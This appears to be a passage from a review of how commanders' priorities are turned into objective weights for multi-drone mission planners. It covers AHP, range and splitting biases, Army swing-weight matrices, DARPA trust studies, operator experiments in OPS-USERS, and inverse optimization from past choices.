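In Saaty's *analytic hierarchy process*, a person states how many times more important one objective is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the commander says that coverage is 3 times as important as speed and 5 times as important as fuel, and that speed is twice as important as fuel. The analyst enters these ratios and their reciprocals in a grid, takes the geometric mean of each row (here the cube root of the product), and divides each mean by the total of the means to get the objectives' weights.

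| | Coverage | Speed | Fuel | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Speed | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Fuel | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Saaty's own method uses the grid's main eigenvector, which for three objectives gives the same weights.

The answers are slightly inconsistent, because 3 × 2 is 6 and the commander said 5. To measure the inconsistency, the analyst multiplies the grid by the weights, which enlarges them all by the same factor $\lambda$. With perfectly consistent answers, $\lambda$ equals the number of objectives, $n$. Here it is 3.004. The consistency index is $(\lambda - n)/(n-1)$, or about 0.002. Dividing it by 0.58, the average index for random grids of this size, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003. Saaty accepts ratios up to about 0.1. If the commander had said that fuel was twice as important as speed, the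 ratio would be 0.14, and the analyst should ask again.

This check only detects answers that contradict each other, so it misses the error when a commander consistently thinks of the wrong range. The question about importance doesn't specify a range.

The method can also rate the plans themselves in pairs, which led to a long dispute. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of one plan can reverse the ranking of the original plans. Suppose speed and safety have equal weight, plan B is four times as good as plan A on speed, and A is three times as good as B on safety. The method divides one point per objective among the plans. A gets 0.2 for speed and 0.75 for safety, B gets 0.8 and 0.25, and B wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If we add plan C, which is identical to B on both objectives, the method splits between B and C points that previously went to B alone. B and C then score 0.322 each,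 and A wins with 0.356.

Dyer argued in 1990 that such rankings were arbitrary and that borrowing the scaling of multi-attribute utility would fix them. Saaty replied that copies can legitimately make an option less valuable when people judge options relative to each other, and that analysts can otherwise rate each option against a fixed standard. His first point may hold for buying sensors, where a second identical one is often worth less, but it's hard to see how it applies to a commander who will fly only one plan. Planning software routinely produces near-duplicate plans, so rating each plan against a fixed standard is safer.

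### Weights that don't follow the range

*Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978), a DARPA-sponsored study, was one of the first to test whether people adjust their weights when the range of alternatives changes. Participants hardly changed their weights. The results suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and ignore changes in the options that look accidental.

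Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little for attribute ranges, whether they stated ratios directly or had their weights inferred by regression. The bias was smaller with regression. They introduced an index of *range sensitivity*, which is 1 if people adjust as much as the theory requires and 0 if they don't adjust. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 in their data and averaged 0.34.

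Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods of weighting objectives in two experiments. Monat gives the range sensitivity of the weights as 0.12 for direct ratings of importance, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for tradeoffs. So swing weighting removes much, but not all, of the error.

What remains can still change a decision. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and the cheapest, a Cavalier, is no better than either of the others on anything else. If the cheapest scores 10 for price and the dearest 0, the totals depend on how far the buyer adjusts the weights:

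| Range sensitivity | Weight on price | Cavalier | Saturn | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.62 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

Monat built a car-buying example to show the problem. The buyer chooses the worst car to save $200, even with the sensitivity to range that Fischer measured for swing weights. Monat accepts that adjusting weights poorly to the range often makes no difference. It does the most harm when a heavily weighted objective hardly varies between the options.

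Monat's remedy is to fix the ends of each scale from the decision-maker's experience, not from the current options. A drone team could score time from 0 to 120 minutes on every mission, for example, so the weights wouldn't have to change from day to day. Monat would combine these scales with ordinary importance weights, because he thinks swing weights would count the range twice. That seems wrong, since a weight in the additive formula always multiplies the swing from one end of the scale to the other, and asking about that swing counts the range only once.

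In two of the studies Monat reviews, the participants were students, who judged exam results in one and apartments in the other. None of this evidence comes from commanders. Officers who know their missions well might adjust better, or they might have firmer ideas of importance and adjust less.

### More detail, more weight

How an analyst lists the objectives also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives, described by three, four, five or six measures in total. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting techniques, though less with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options.

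One explanation is that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) base a correction on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. Suppose an officer considers speed and economy equally important. If the form lists speed once but divides economy into fuel, distance and flight time, equal weights on the four items give economy 75% of the total. An officer who adjusts only halfway to the intended 50% still gives economy 62.5%.

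Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier experiments averaged weights over large groups. Averaging moves weights towards equality even if no individual's weights are biased that way. If one officer weights speed and safety 80 to 20 and another weights them 20 to 80, the average is 50 to 50, though neither officer weights them equally. So group averages are poor evidence of bias in individuals.

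Some other evidence, however, suggests flattening. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work by Rezaei in which people estimated weights whose true values were known. Using swing weighting and a similar method, people gave the important objectives too little weight and the unimportant ones too much. Weights that are too equal are a particular problem for a planner when a top priority competes with many small tasks, as the radar does with the junctions.

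### Weights in military staff work

Parnell and Trainor developed their *swing weight matrix* at West Point for two reasons. Many analysts still used importance weights, and even students who said they understood swing weights went back to importance when they weighted measures they thought they knew. The existing methods also didn't record why each weight was chosen, which made the weights hard to justify to senior reviewers. The columns of the matrix show how important a measure is, and the rows show how much it varies between the options. The team places every measure in a cell and gives each cell a number. Weights must fall as importance or variation falls. No fixed rule decides whether a very important measure that hardly varies should get more weight than a less important one that varies a lot, so the team has to judge that case.

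The best-documented use is the US Army's 2005 review of which bases to close, which assessed about 100 sites on 40 measures. The analysts defined a measure's importance as how hard it would be for the Army to change it. Land for manoeuvring tanks got 100 points, because the Army can hardly buy more, and urban warfare training facilities got 10. Dividing each measure's points by the total gave the land about 5.4% of the weight and the urban facilities 0.5%.

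A senior decision-maker objected to the weight given to urban training, which he said was critical to the war on terrorism. He accepted the weight when the analysts explained that the Army could build an urban training facility at another base. He and the analysts had meant different things by "important", and they found out only because the matrix recorded the reason for the weight.

When the real data arrived, the analysts moved some measures up or down a row because they varied more or less than expected. The experiments suggest that adjusting for range this way is more sensible than relying on people's intuition. One of Parnell and Trainor's colleagues describes the difficulty of teaching variation: "You explain it, they seem to get it, and they forget."

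The only evidence for the matrix is that clients accepted it, which does not show that its weights were more accurate. In another study, on where to site a military mission, stakeholders preferred cells that the analysts had already filled with numbers. This saves time, but the analysts' numbers may anchor the stakeholders' judgments. For groups, Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure in which each person spreads 100 points over the measures, those with outlying weights explain their reasons, and everyone votes again until they agree on the order of the measures. The group then averages the weights, which again pulls them towards equality. Parnell and Trainor also record any remaining disagreement and test whether it changes the preferred option.

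US targeting doctrine requires less than this. Staffs draw up a *high-payoff target list*, which ranks the types of target whose loss would most help the friendly plan. An *attack guidance matrix* then specifies when and how to attack each type and what effect to achieve. The list can rank radars above road junctions, but it doesn't give the ratio that determined the result in the radar example.

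Staffs also compare courses of action in a decision matrix, as described in an article in Army Chemical Review. On each criterion, the best course gets 1 and the next gets 2. The staff multiplies these ranks by the criterion's weight, and the course with the lowest total wins. In the article's example, two courses tie without weights, and weighting the least important criterion most heavily would lead the staff to choose the wrong one. Ranks also discard the size of every difference. A route 1 km shorter gains as much as one 50 km shorter, so no choice of weights can take the range of route lengths into account.

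### Four drone operators and their choices

*A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support* (Ramirez-Atencia, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Camacho, 2024) reports the closest test with drones. Planning software produced 3 to 38 plans for each of 12 missions. Four expert drone operators picked the best plan for each mission under six priority profiles, such as "time" or "risk". Each profile consisted of ratings for eleven criteria, from very low to very high. The researchers ranked the plans with 16 formulas and scored each formula by how high it ranked the operator's choice, from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

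The best formula was a fuzzy version of the VIKOR method. VIKOR combines the weighted sum of a plan's shortfalls from the best values with the plan's largest weighted shortfall. The fuzzy version treated each rating as a range of weights, so that "high" covered 0.55 to 0.85.

The choice of formula mattered much more than whether it was fuzzy. Fuzzy VIKOR beat the plain weighted sum by 0.166 but ordinary VIKOR by only 0.008, and ordinary VIKOR beat all five of the other fuzzy methods. Ramirez-Atencia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fuzzy methods suit the problem better. VIKOR may have beaten the weighted sum because operators dislike plans that do very badly on one criterion, which a weighted sum tolerates. The difference may also come from how the formulas scale the criteria, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

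The formulas performed worst on the "balanced" profile, followed by "time". Ramirez-Atencia and colleagues suggest that the experts' idea of balance differs from the one used in the algorithms. The list of criteria may be part of the reason. Cost, fuel, distance and flight time all rise with the amount of flying, so giving all eleven criteria the same weight puts 36% on flying and 9% on finishing early. In the "time" profile, finishing early has the top rating and four kinds of risk are rated low. Converted to weights, finishing early gets 16% and the four risks together get 25%, so an operator who took the name "time" literally would rank plans differently.

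Four people are too few to show what drone operators in general prefer. The operators also chose according to profiles that the researchers had written, so the study tests how well a formula turns given words into a plan but does not test whether the operators could have stated their own priorities. In at least half of the missions, there were five plans or fewer, so a difference of one place in the ranking changed the score by 0.25 or more.

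### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Khannoussi et al. build a decision engine for drones that is designed to follow the operator's own priorities. They start from an earlier hypothesis that operators will trust a drone whose decisions are consistent with those priorities. DARPA's In the Moment programme has tested a similar hypothesis with battlefield medics. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, writes that the programme aims to develop algorithms for triage (deciding which casualties to treat first) that match trusted humans on key attributes, and to measure how close the match is.

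The programme presents medics with hard choices between casualties and infers their attributes from the answers, rather than asking them for weights. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 such choices per person in each scenario. They used fewer and estimated a distribution from the answers they had.

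Their first study had 10 participants, including laypeople, and found that decision-makers formed distinct clusters. In the second, which had 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, a closer match between person and AI did not significantly predict trust. For the third, they simplified the scenarios and showed a severity score for each injury. The match now predicted trust for one attribute, the preference for saving the most lives, but not clearly for the other, which concerned patients' later quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, the match predicted trust for both. This is encouraging, but they developed the method after seeing the weak result, so it needs testing on new participants.

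*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a test with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The correlation between how closely an AI matched a participant and how much the participant trusted it was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so the match explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between a matched AI and an unmatched one, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time. The two results are compatible because a small but consistent preference can decide a forced choice.

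Trust is also a limited test of whether the priorities are right. One of the attributes is how strongly a medic favours patients from their own unit. An AI that copied this preference would match the medic well, whether or not the army wants its medics to have it. A drone planner matched to a staff officer's preferences could likewise depart from the commander's priorities, and the officer would have no reason to distrust it.

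British medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. They weren't told until afterwards that AI had made the decisions they reviewed. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026) describes the trials' design but gives no results.

The programme's second phase moves to cybersecurity, where confidentiality, integrity and availability compete. *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes software that predicts which attributes matter in a situation and weighs them against each other. DARPA aims to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85%. A system could reach that target without anyone having checked how much of one attribute it trades for another.

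## Experiments in which operators change the planner's objective

An operator who can't give accurate weights before a mission may still notice during it that the vehicles are doing the wrong thing, and correct the weights then. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested this with thirty people who each supervised four simulated vehicles. Twenty of them could change the objective function during the mission.

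The idea came partly from an earlier experiment in which participants could not change the planner's objective. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a thesis on the thirty-person experiment, reports that about 35% of participants in the earlier one found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

### Five boxes to tick

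The OPS-USERS simulation had a fixed-wing drone, a rotary-wing drone, a boat and an armed drone. They searched for ten moving targets (tanks or boats). CBBA, the auction in which drones bid on bundles of tasks, divided the work. The operator identified each target, gave it a priority, marked areas to search and approved every missile launch, but couldn't assign a task to a particular vehicle.

Ten people used a fixed objective, which rewarded assigning many tasks, weighted by priority, and keeping switching times short. The other twenty chose among five quantities: area covered, search tasks the operator had marked, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. Ten could select only one at a time, and ten could select any combination. Selected quantities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones 0.05, except for hostile targets destroyed, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so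 that the planner wouldn't plan strikes nobody had asked for.

Clare and colleagues let operators turn objectives only "on" or "off" because people who adjust a number from a starting value tend to adjust it too little. The designers still set the relative weights. After pilot tests, they chose 1 and 0.05 because these weights made the vehicles behave in a way that seemed intuitive.

If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, selecting only one ranks it almost strictly above the others. Suppose an operator selects only tracking and the team has found six targets. Tracking one more target adds 1/6, or about 0.17, while perfect scores on area, search tasks and fuel together add only 0.15.

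Even when the selected quantities have equal weights, one task can add more to the score than another. The planner scored tracking by the share of known targets it tracked, and destruction by the share of eligible hostile targets it destroyed. If these are simple ratios, and there are ten known targets and two eligible hostile ones, destroying one hostile target adds 0.5 and tracking one target adds 0.1. Three of the twenty operators noticed that the planner seemed to prioritise some selected quantities over others, although they had been told that the weights were equal. Clare suggests that the planner's poor performance or design might be the cause, but this difference in scale alone could produce the effect.

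### Three groups, two missions

Each operator flew two 20-minute missions. The rules of engagement (orders about priorities and the use of force) stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. Under the changing rules, the operator first had to search as much area as possible, then search two named quadrants, then track targets closely, and finally destroy all hostile targets. The rules forbade strikes for the first ten minutes.

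The table gives averages for each group of ten. Where there are two figures, the first is for the mission with constant rules and the second for the one with changing rules.

| | Fixed objective | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 72%, 90% | 87%, 91% | 84%, 89% |
| Area covered | 61%, 60% | 62%, 61% | 64%, 63% |
| Targets found in the first 5 minutes, changing rules | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
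| Correct answers to questions about the mission | 80%, 70% | 75%, 85% | 95%, 95% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.6, 2.6 | 2.9, 2.8 | 3.7, 3.2 |
| Changes to the objective per mission | none possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who struck a target when forbidden | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall performance, measured by area covered, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. With groups of only ten, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. However, the gap in targets found was largest in the mission with constant rules. When the rules changed, which is when a changeable objective should help most, all three groups found about 90% of the targets. The fixed-objective group could still steer the vehicles by marking areas to search.

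The group with free combination had better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what was happening. They answered more questions correctly and were better than the fixed-objective group at relabelling unknown targets when new intelligence arrived. The question scores seem to rest on few answers. They are consistent with two questions per mission. If so, the scores of 95% and 70% in the changing mission correspond to one wrong answer and six wrong answers.

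A flaw in the interface also complicates the comparison. The fixed-objective group couldn't stop the planner from proposing strikes during the ten minutes when the rules forbade them. To refuse a strike, the operator had to click a button that also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten operators in the group had to do this at least once, and many never changed the label back. Clare therefore excluded the group from the comparison of hostile targets destroyed under changing rules. The extra work may also help explain why the group took 22 seconds to answer a question asked about four minutes into that mission, while the others took 9.

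Clare counts about 36 statistical tests and notes that a couple would probably look significant by chance. After a strict correction, free combination still significantly raised people's confidence and their ratings of their own performance compared with the fixed objective, and the single-choice group still made significantly more changes. The advantage in situation awareness was no longer significant. The best-supported benefit of free combination is therefore that people felt better about how they were doing, without a measurable improvement in the mission. That could be a problem if it makes operators check the plans less carefully.

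### Why a single choice caused trouble

The single-choice group changed the objective about once every 42 seconds, more than twice as often as the group with free combination. The rules help explain the difference. After ten minutes, the operator had to track targets first, save fuel second and destroy hostile targets third. Selecting only tracking set the weight of strikes to 0, so an operator who wanted all three had to keep switching. With free combination, the operator could select all three and stop switching, but the planner then weighted them equally instead of in order of priority.

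Limiting operators to a single choice did help when there was only one goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, these operators found about one more target than the others. Operators who could combine objectives freely could have selected area coverage alone and had the same objective, so the extra options seem to have led some of them away from the best setting.

All three operators who broke the rules were in the single-choice group. Clare and colleagues think the frequent changes probably led to the errors. This is weak evidence, because three people picked at random from the thirty would all be in the same group about 9% of the time.

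The errors also show a problem with using a weight to enforce a prohibition. A weight of 0 prevented strikes only until the operator selected "destroy hostiles". Each forbidden strike then needed the operator's approval, and three operators gave it. A constraint blocking all strikes for ten minutes would have prevented the errors whatever the operator selected, and spared the fixed-objective group the repeated refusals.

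### "I felt like I had to trick it"

Some operators who could change the objective still found the planner hard to understand. One who could combine criteria freely wrote that the planner made obviously poor decisions, and added, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Another, who could choose only one criterion at a time, couldn't see why tasks stayed unassigned while vehicles seemed idle. Just over half of all participants wanted to assign tasks to particular vehicles themselves.

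Clare points out that the planner may have been accounting for things the operators overlooked, such as a vehicle that would soon need fuel. But auctions of this kind can leave useful tasks undone, as with the two targets on one road, so the complaints may have been justified. The participants had about 45 minutes of training and couldn't tell a good decision they didn't understand from a bad one.

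Operators trick a planner when they enter priorities they don't hold to get a plan they want. For example, an operator might select area coverage just to make a drone leave a target. Anyone who later used the record of that choice to learn the operator's priorities would wrongly conclude that the operator valued area coverage.

Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators only set the weights better than the designers had or achieved something the planner couldn't have achieved alone. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the fixed objective stayed the same even when the rules changed. A fairer comparison would include a planner that automatically switches to weights the designers had prepared for each set of rules. If that planner did as well, the operators' contribution would have been to enter the new orders, which software could also do.

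### Operators who add their own objectives

In an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, described by Clare and colleagues, six participants planned missions for several drones before take-off. Some versions of the software let them use sliders to set the weights of target value, risk, missile use, distance and mission time. Their instructions were to maximise target value and minimise time.

By those two measures, the best plans came from a version that gave people no control over the weights. Yet people rated the version with the most control highest and trusted its plans more. In discussions afterwards, they said they had applied their own limits on risk and considered factors other than value and time.

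Whether the participants' plans were worse depends on why the instructions left out risk. They may have corrected a mistake if the commander had forgotten it, but if the commander had already decided to accept the risk, they were replacing the commander's priorities with their own. The planner's score is the same in both cases. A study of six people can't establish how common this is, but it shows that letting an operator change the weights doesn't necessarily bring the plan closer to the commander's intent.

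Other studies of military planning software also find no simple advantage for operator control. *Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* compared three ways of dividing the work between a person and a planner, and found that none was clearly best across its measures. In a study of Tomahawk missile planning that Clare describes, people ranked criteria to adjust the planner's weights. They performed no better than with a more manual method, but needed significantly fewer steps.

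### Outdoor flights

*Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) reports outdoor tests in which three quadrotors and one fixed-wing drone supported a cargo drone's resupply mission. CBBA allocated the tasks, and one operator added and changed tasks without controlling individual drones. Thirteen of the fourteen trials achieved the mission's objectives.

The tests also showed some churning, linked to uncertain conditions outdoors. An operator who changes the objective adds another source of replanning. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) discusses the outdoor flights and the effects, in simulation, of changing the objective. The thirteen successes show that one person can supervise such a team outdoors, but they do not establish that changing the objective's weights in flight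 would help.

Operators may also want to control how often they see new plans. In Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, most operators adjusted the rate of prompts when they could. In an earlier experiment, very frequent replanning raised workload and lowered performance. Changing the objective every 42 seconds could have similar effects. In the thirty-person experiment, operators who changed the objective in a larger share of their planning sessions also tracked targets for less of the time, although this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

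### Showing what a plan gives up

A planner usually outputs one score, which doesn't much help someone decide whether to change the formula. In the radar example, the best score barely changes when the drone switches from the junctions to the radar.

The OPS-USERS software displayed three schedules side by side: the current one, the planner's proposal and a working version that the operator could edit. For each, it showed the area the vehicles would search and the percentages of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would serve. When the planner found a schedule that scored at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashed and a sound played.

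In the radar example, the radar is the only high-priority task and the junctions are low-priority, so the junction plan serves 0% of the high-priority tasks and 100% of the low-priority ones. An officer could immediately see from these percentages that something might be wrong, even without knowing the weights. Percentages are less useful when there are many tasks at each level, because a plan that serves 90% of the tasks at a level can still leave out the radar that matters most.

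The operator could also ask a *what-if query* by dragging an unassigned task into the working schedule, and the planner then tried to build a new plan around it. If the officer drags in the radar, the display changes to 100% of high-priority tasks and 0% of low-priority ones. The officer can see that including the radar means dropping four junctions and decide whether to accept that, without assigning a number to either. The query changes the plan but not the weights, so the planner could later propose dropping the radar again.

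Another option is to show the commander a set of efficient plans to choose from. The set can include plans that no slider setting would select, such as the split between the two sectors. But comparing the plans takes time. Forest's participants could spend up to 15 minutes on a plan, whereas an operator with vehicles already in the air may have seconds.

Operators can also use a display to learn how objectives trade off before committing to a plan. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions* describes a model that predicts how the parameters of a swarm mission affect each other, so that an operator can judge how many vehicles to assign. The predictions can also help the operator notice when the swarm isn't performing as expected.

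Sometimes the best compromise breaks the commander's stated requirements, as when a commander who requires 5 hours in each sector would accept 4. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) examines planning agents that offer such alternatives for travel plans. In its user study, some alternatives make up for breaking the request with something the traveller values, while others offer something the traveller doesn't care about. A person who understands the trade should accept the first kind and reject the second. A drone display could be tested the same way, with a plan that misses a required target but saves fuel the unit doesn't need.

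### Recent tests of displays

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see more of a planner's reasoning. In their first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions, choosing one of two uncrewed vehicles for each. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them. A recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 80% of the time.

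The simpler display showed the weights as percentages, such as 40, 40 and 20. The fuller one also showed which vehicle the recommender rated better on each objective, with bars for the scores and symbols for factors such as rain. A careful student could use the bars to find the recommender's errors, because they left out any factor it had missed and showed the wrong value for any it had miscalculated.

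The fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate. When students could choose the display for each mission, they selected the fuller one 41% of the time, mostly for missions that seemed difficult. Having the choice didn't improve accuracy. Students also didn't ask for more information when the mission was labelled high-risk, although a mistake then cost them more of their bonus. However, when Tatasciore and colleagues combined these results with those from their earlier experiments, fuller displays improved accuracy, reduced workload and raised trust.

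The task tests only part of what a commander has to do. With weights of 80, 10 and 10, students only had to find which vehicle was better on the first objective. With 40, 40 and 20, they had to find which was better on two of the three. The size of the differences apparently didn't matter, so a vehicle that arrived one minute earlier gained as much as one that arrived an hour earlier. Students could choose correctly without considering how much fuel a minute was worth.

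In a related experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the extra information from the recommendation. The information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, although they had expected it to help more without one. This is a reason to give operators a proposed plan along with any charts of the tradeoffs, so that they have something specific to check.

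*SHRIMP* (2026) compared letting people see a robot's task plan with letting them edit it. Seeing the plan did not significantly change how much control people felt they had or how transparent they found the system. When they could also edit the plan, their average rating for control was 3.50, against 3.15 with no plan shown, and their rating for transparency was 4.77, against 4.34. But editing increased workload from 30 with the view-only version to 38, and didn't significantly improve task success. Similarly, in the OPS-USERS experiment, control made people more confident but did not measurably improve the mission.

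### Borrowed priorities

In most of these experiments, participants were given the priorities. Tatasciore's students received weights as percentages, and the OPS-USERS operators received orders by text message. Their job was more like that of a staff officer who turns a commander's order into weights than that of the commander.

Researchers assign priorities to participants because they need to know which plan is right to measure whether someone chose it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) gives participants a set of priorities and asks whether a robot's route is the best one for those priorities. Most of the routes come from an objective with different priorities, so the task tests whether people can catch a plan that is optimal for the wrong weights. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) assigns a number to each property of a plan because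 experts with real preferences are hard to recruit. It acknowledges that this contradicts its assumption that such preferences are difficult to express as numbers.

The fact that a student correctly follows assigned weights is no evidence that a commander has stable weights to enter. The student also doesn't have to explain a lost drone to the unit that needed it, or live with a casualty. The OPS-USERS participants earned $10 an hour, with a $100 gift card for the best performer, so they had little reason to protect anything the experiment didn't measure.

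Only one of the thirty participants had served in the military. Clare and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same software in which military experience made no difference to performance or workload. That gives some reassurance that military operators would handle the interface similarly, but it doesn't show that officers would choose the same priorities.

Clare (2013) found in *Modeling real-time human-automation collaborative scheduling of unmanned vehicles* that people who often played video games were more inclined to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than gamers primed to trust it more. Results from young students may therefore depend partly on how much they play and what they hear about the planner beforehand.

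A 20-minute mission is also too short to show some consequences of changing priorities. An operator who neglects fuel or low-priority targets may finish before either matters, and losing a vehicle has no effect on the next day's work. In a longer operation, the operator might learn which settings work, or might keep responding to the latest message and leave older tasks undone. Testing this would require officers to use the planner for days, with vehicles and unfinished tasks carried over from one mission to the next.

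## Inferring weights from planners' past choices

A commander who can't state an exchange rate between goals may still have been using one for years. *Inverse optimization* tries to recover it from past decisions. It finds an objective, or constraints, that would make those decisions optimal or nearly so, whereas ordinary optimization starts from an objective and finds the best decision (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021, *Inverse Optimization*).

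The method assumes that each recorded plan was the best one available that day. If the commander chose plan $x_i$ on day $i$, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_k w_k z_k(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_k w_k z_k(x) \quad \text{for every plan } x \text{ that was feasible on day } i$$

where $z_k(x)$ again measures how well plan $x$ does on objective $k$. Every alternative that the commander passed over gives one inequality, and each inequality can rule out some weights.

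Suppose the commander once sent a drone to a radar when it could have photographed four junctions instead. The radar's weight is then at least 4 times a junction's. If, on a less windy day, the commander had the drone photograph six junctions instead of going to the radar, the radar's weight is at most 6 times a junction's.

This range predicts that the commander would choose the radar over three junctions, and eight junctions over the radar. Only the choice between the radar and five junctions remains uncertain, and a longer record may not resolve it. If the commander preferred the radar to two junctions on a hundred more days, the range would stay the same, because any weight above 4 already implies that preference.

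### The all-zero solution and imperfect choices

Setting all the weights to zero satisfies every inequality, because every plan then scores zero and whatever the commander chose counts as optimal. The software therefore needs a rule that excludes this solution, such as requiring one weight to equal 1 or the weights to add up to 1.

Sometimes the only solution is to set every weight to zero. In the earlier example with two sectors, no weighted sum could select the plan that split the day between them. If the commander chose that plan, the inequalities hold only when both sectors have a weight of zero, so the choice gives no information about the weights, even though it was sensible.

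Before trusting any inferred weights, it is worth checking whether any set of weights could explain the observed choices. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) describes a linear program that does this for networks of drones, using weighted sums of the drones' own utilities.

More often, the inequalities conflict because people are inconsistent. Suppose the commander also once chose the radar over eight junctions. No weights fit all three choices, so the software gives each choice an error $\varepsilon_i$, the amount by which the best alternative outscores the chosen plan. It then searches for the weights that minimize the total error.

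If the junction's weight is fixed at 1, any radar weight from 6 to 8 gives the smallest total error, 2. One unusual day has moved the estimate from 4–6 to 6–8. If the weights must add up to 1 instead, the best ratio is exactly 8, because a smaller junction weight shrinks the errors. A rule meant only to exclude the all-zero solution therefore also changes the answer. With a longer record, in which the commander had preferred six junctions to the radar on ten occasions, both rules would give 6.

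Another approach is to model the errors as chance. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, assume that a person choosing between plans with scores $S_1$ and $S_2$ picks the first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (S_1 - S_2)}}$$

A higher $\beta$ means the person more reliably picks the plan they value more. If a radar is worth 5 junctions and $\beta$ is 1, the commander picks the radar over four junctions 73% of the time and over eight junctions 5% of the time. A surprising choice between two similar plans is therefore weak evidence about the weights.

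### Delivery drivers' routes

The largest of these tests used delivery routes from Amazon, which released 6,112 routes by experienced drivers in five US cities and another 3,072 for testing. Amazon asked researchers to predict the order in which drivers would visit their stops. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, inferred a cost for travelling between each pair of delivery zones.

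Their method compares the driver's route with the cheapest route under the current costs. It lowers the cost of links that only the driver used and raises the cost of links that only the cheapest route used. The loss function for a driver's route $\hat x$ is

$$C(\hat x) - \min_x \left[\, C(x) - d(\hat x, x) \,\right]$$

where $C$ is the cost of a route and $d$ counts the links on which two routes differ. Subtracting $d$ gives other routes a discount, so the driver's route has to win by a margin. It can't do that if every route costs nothing, so the loss function penalizes the all-zero solution without a separate rule.

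On Amazon's measure, where lower scores mean more similar routes, the method scored 0.0302, which would have placed second against the 48 finalists in Amazon's competition. The method put about 32% of zones in the wrong position, but usually close to the right one. With only a fifth of the training data, it scored 0.0334 and would still have placed second.

These results show that the method predicts well, but they are weaker evidence of what the drivers wanted. A more general version of the method scored 0.0535. Most of the difference probably comes from penalties that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues wrote by hand after noticing that drivers tended to follow the order of Amazon's zone codes. Amazon drew up the zones, so the pattern may reflect the company's planning as much as the drivers' preferences.

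The learned costs also apply only to zones that appear in the training routes. For any other zone, the model falls back on straight-line distance. A drone unit that learned costs this way would have to learn new ones when it moved to a new sector.

### Decoys against anti-ship missiles

*Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) presents apprenticeship scheduling, a method that learns from experts' choices without using weights. The software compares each action an expert took with every other action available at that moment. From these pairs, it learns to predict which of two actions the expert would prefer. It then chooses the action that does best in such comparisons.

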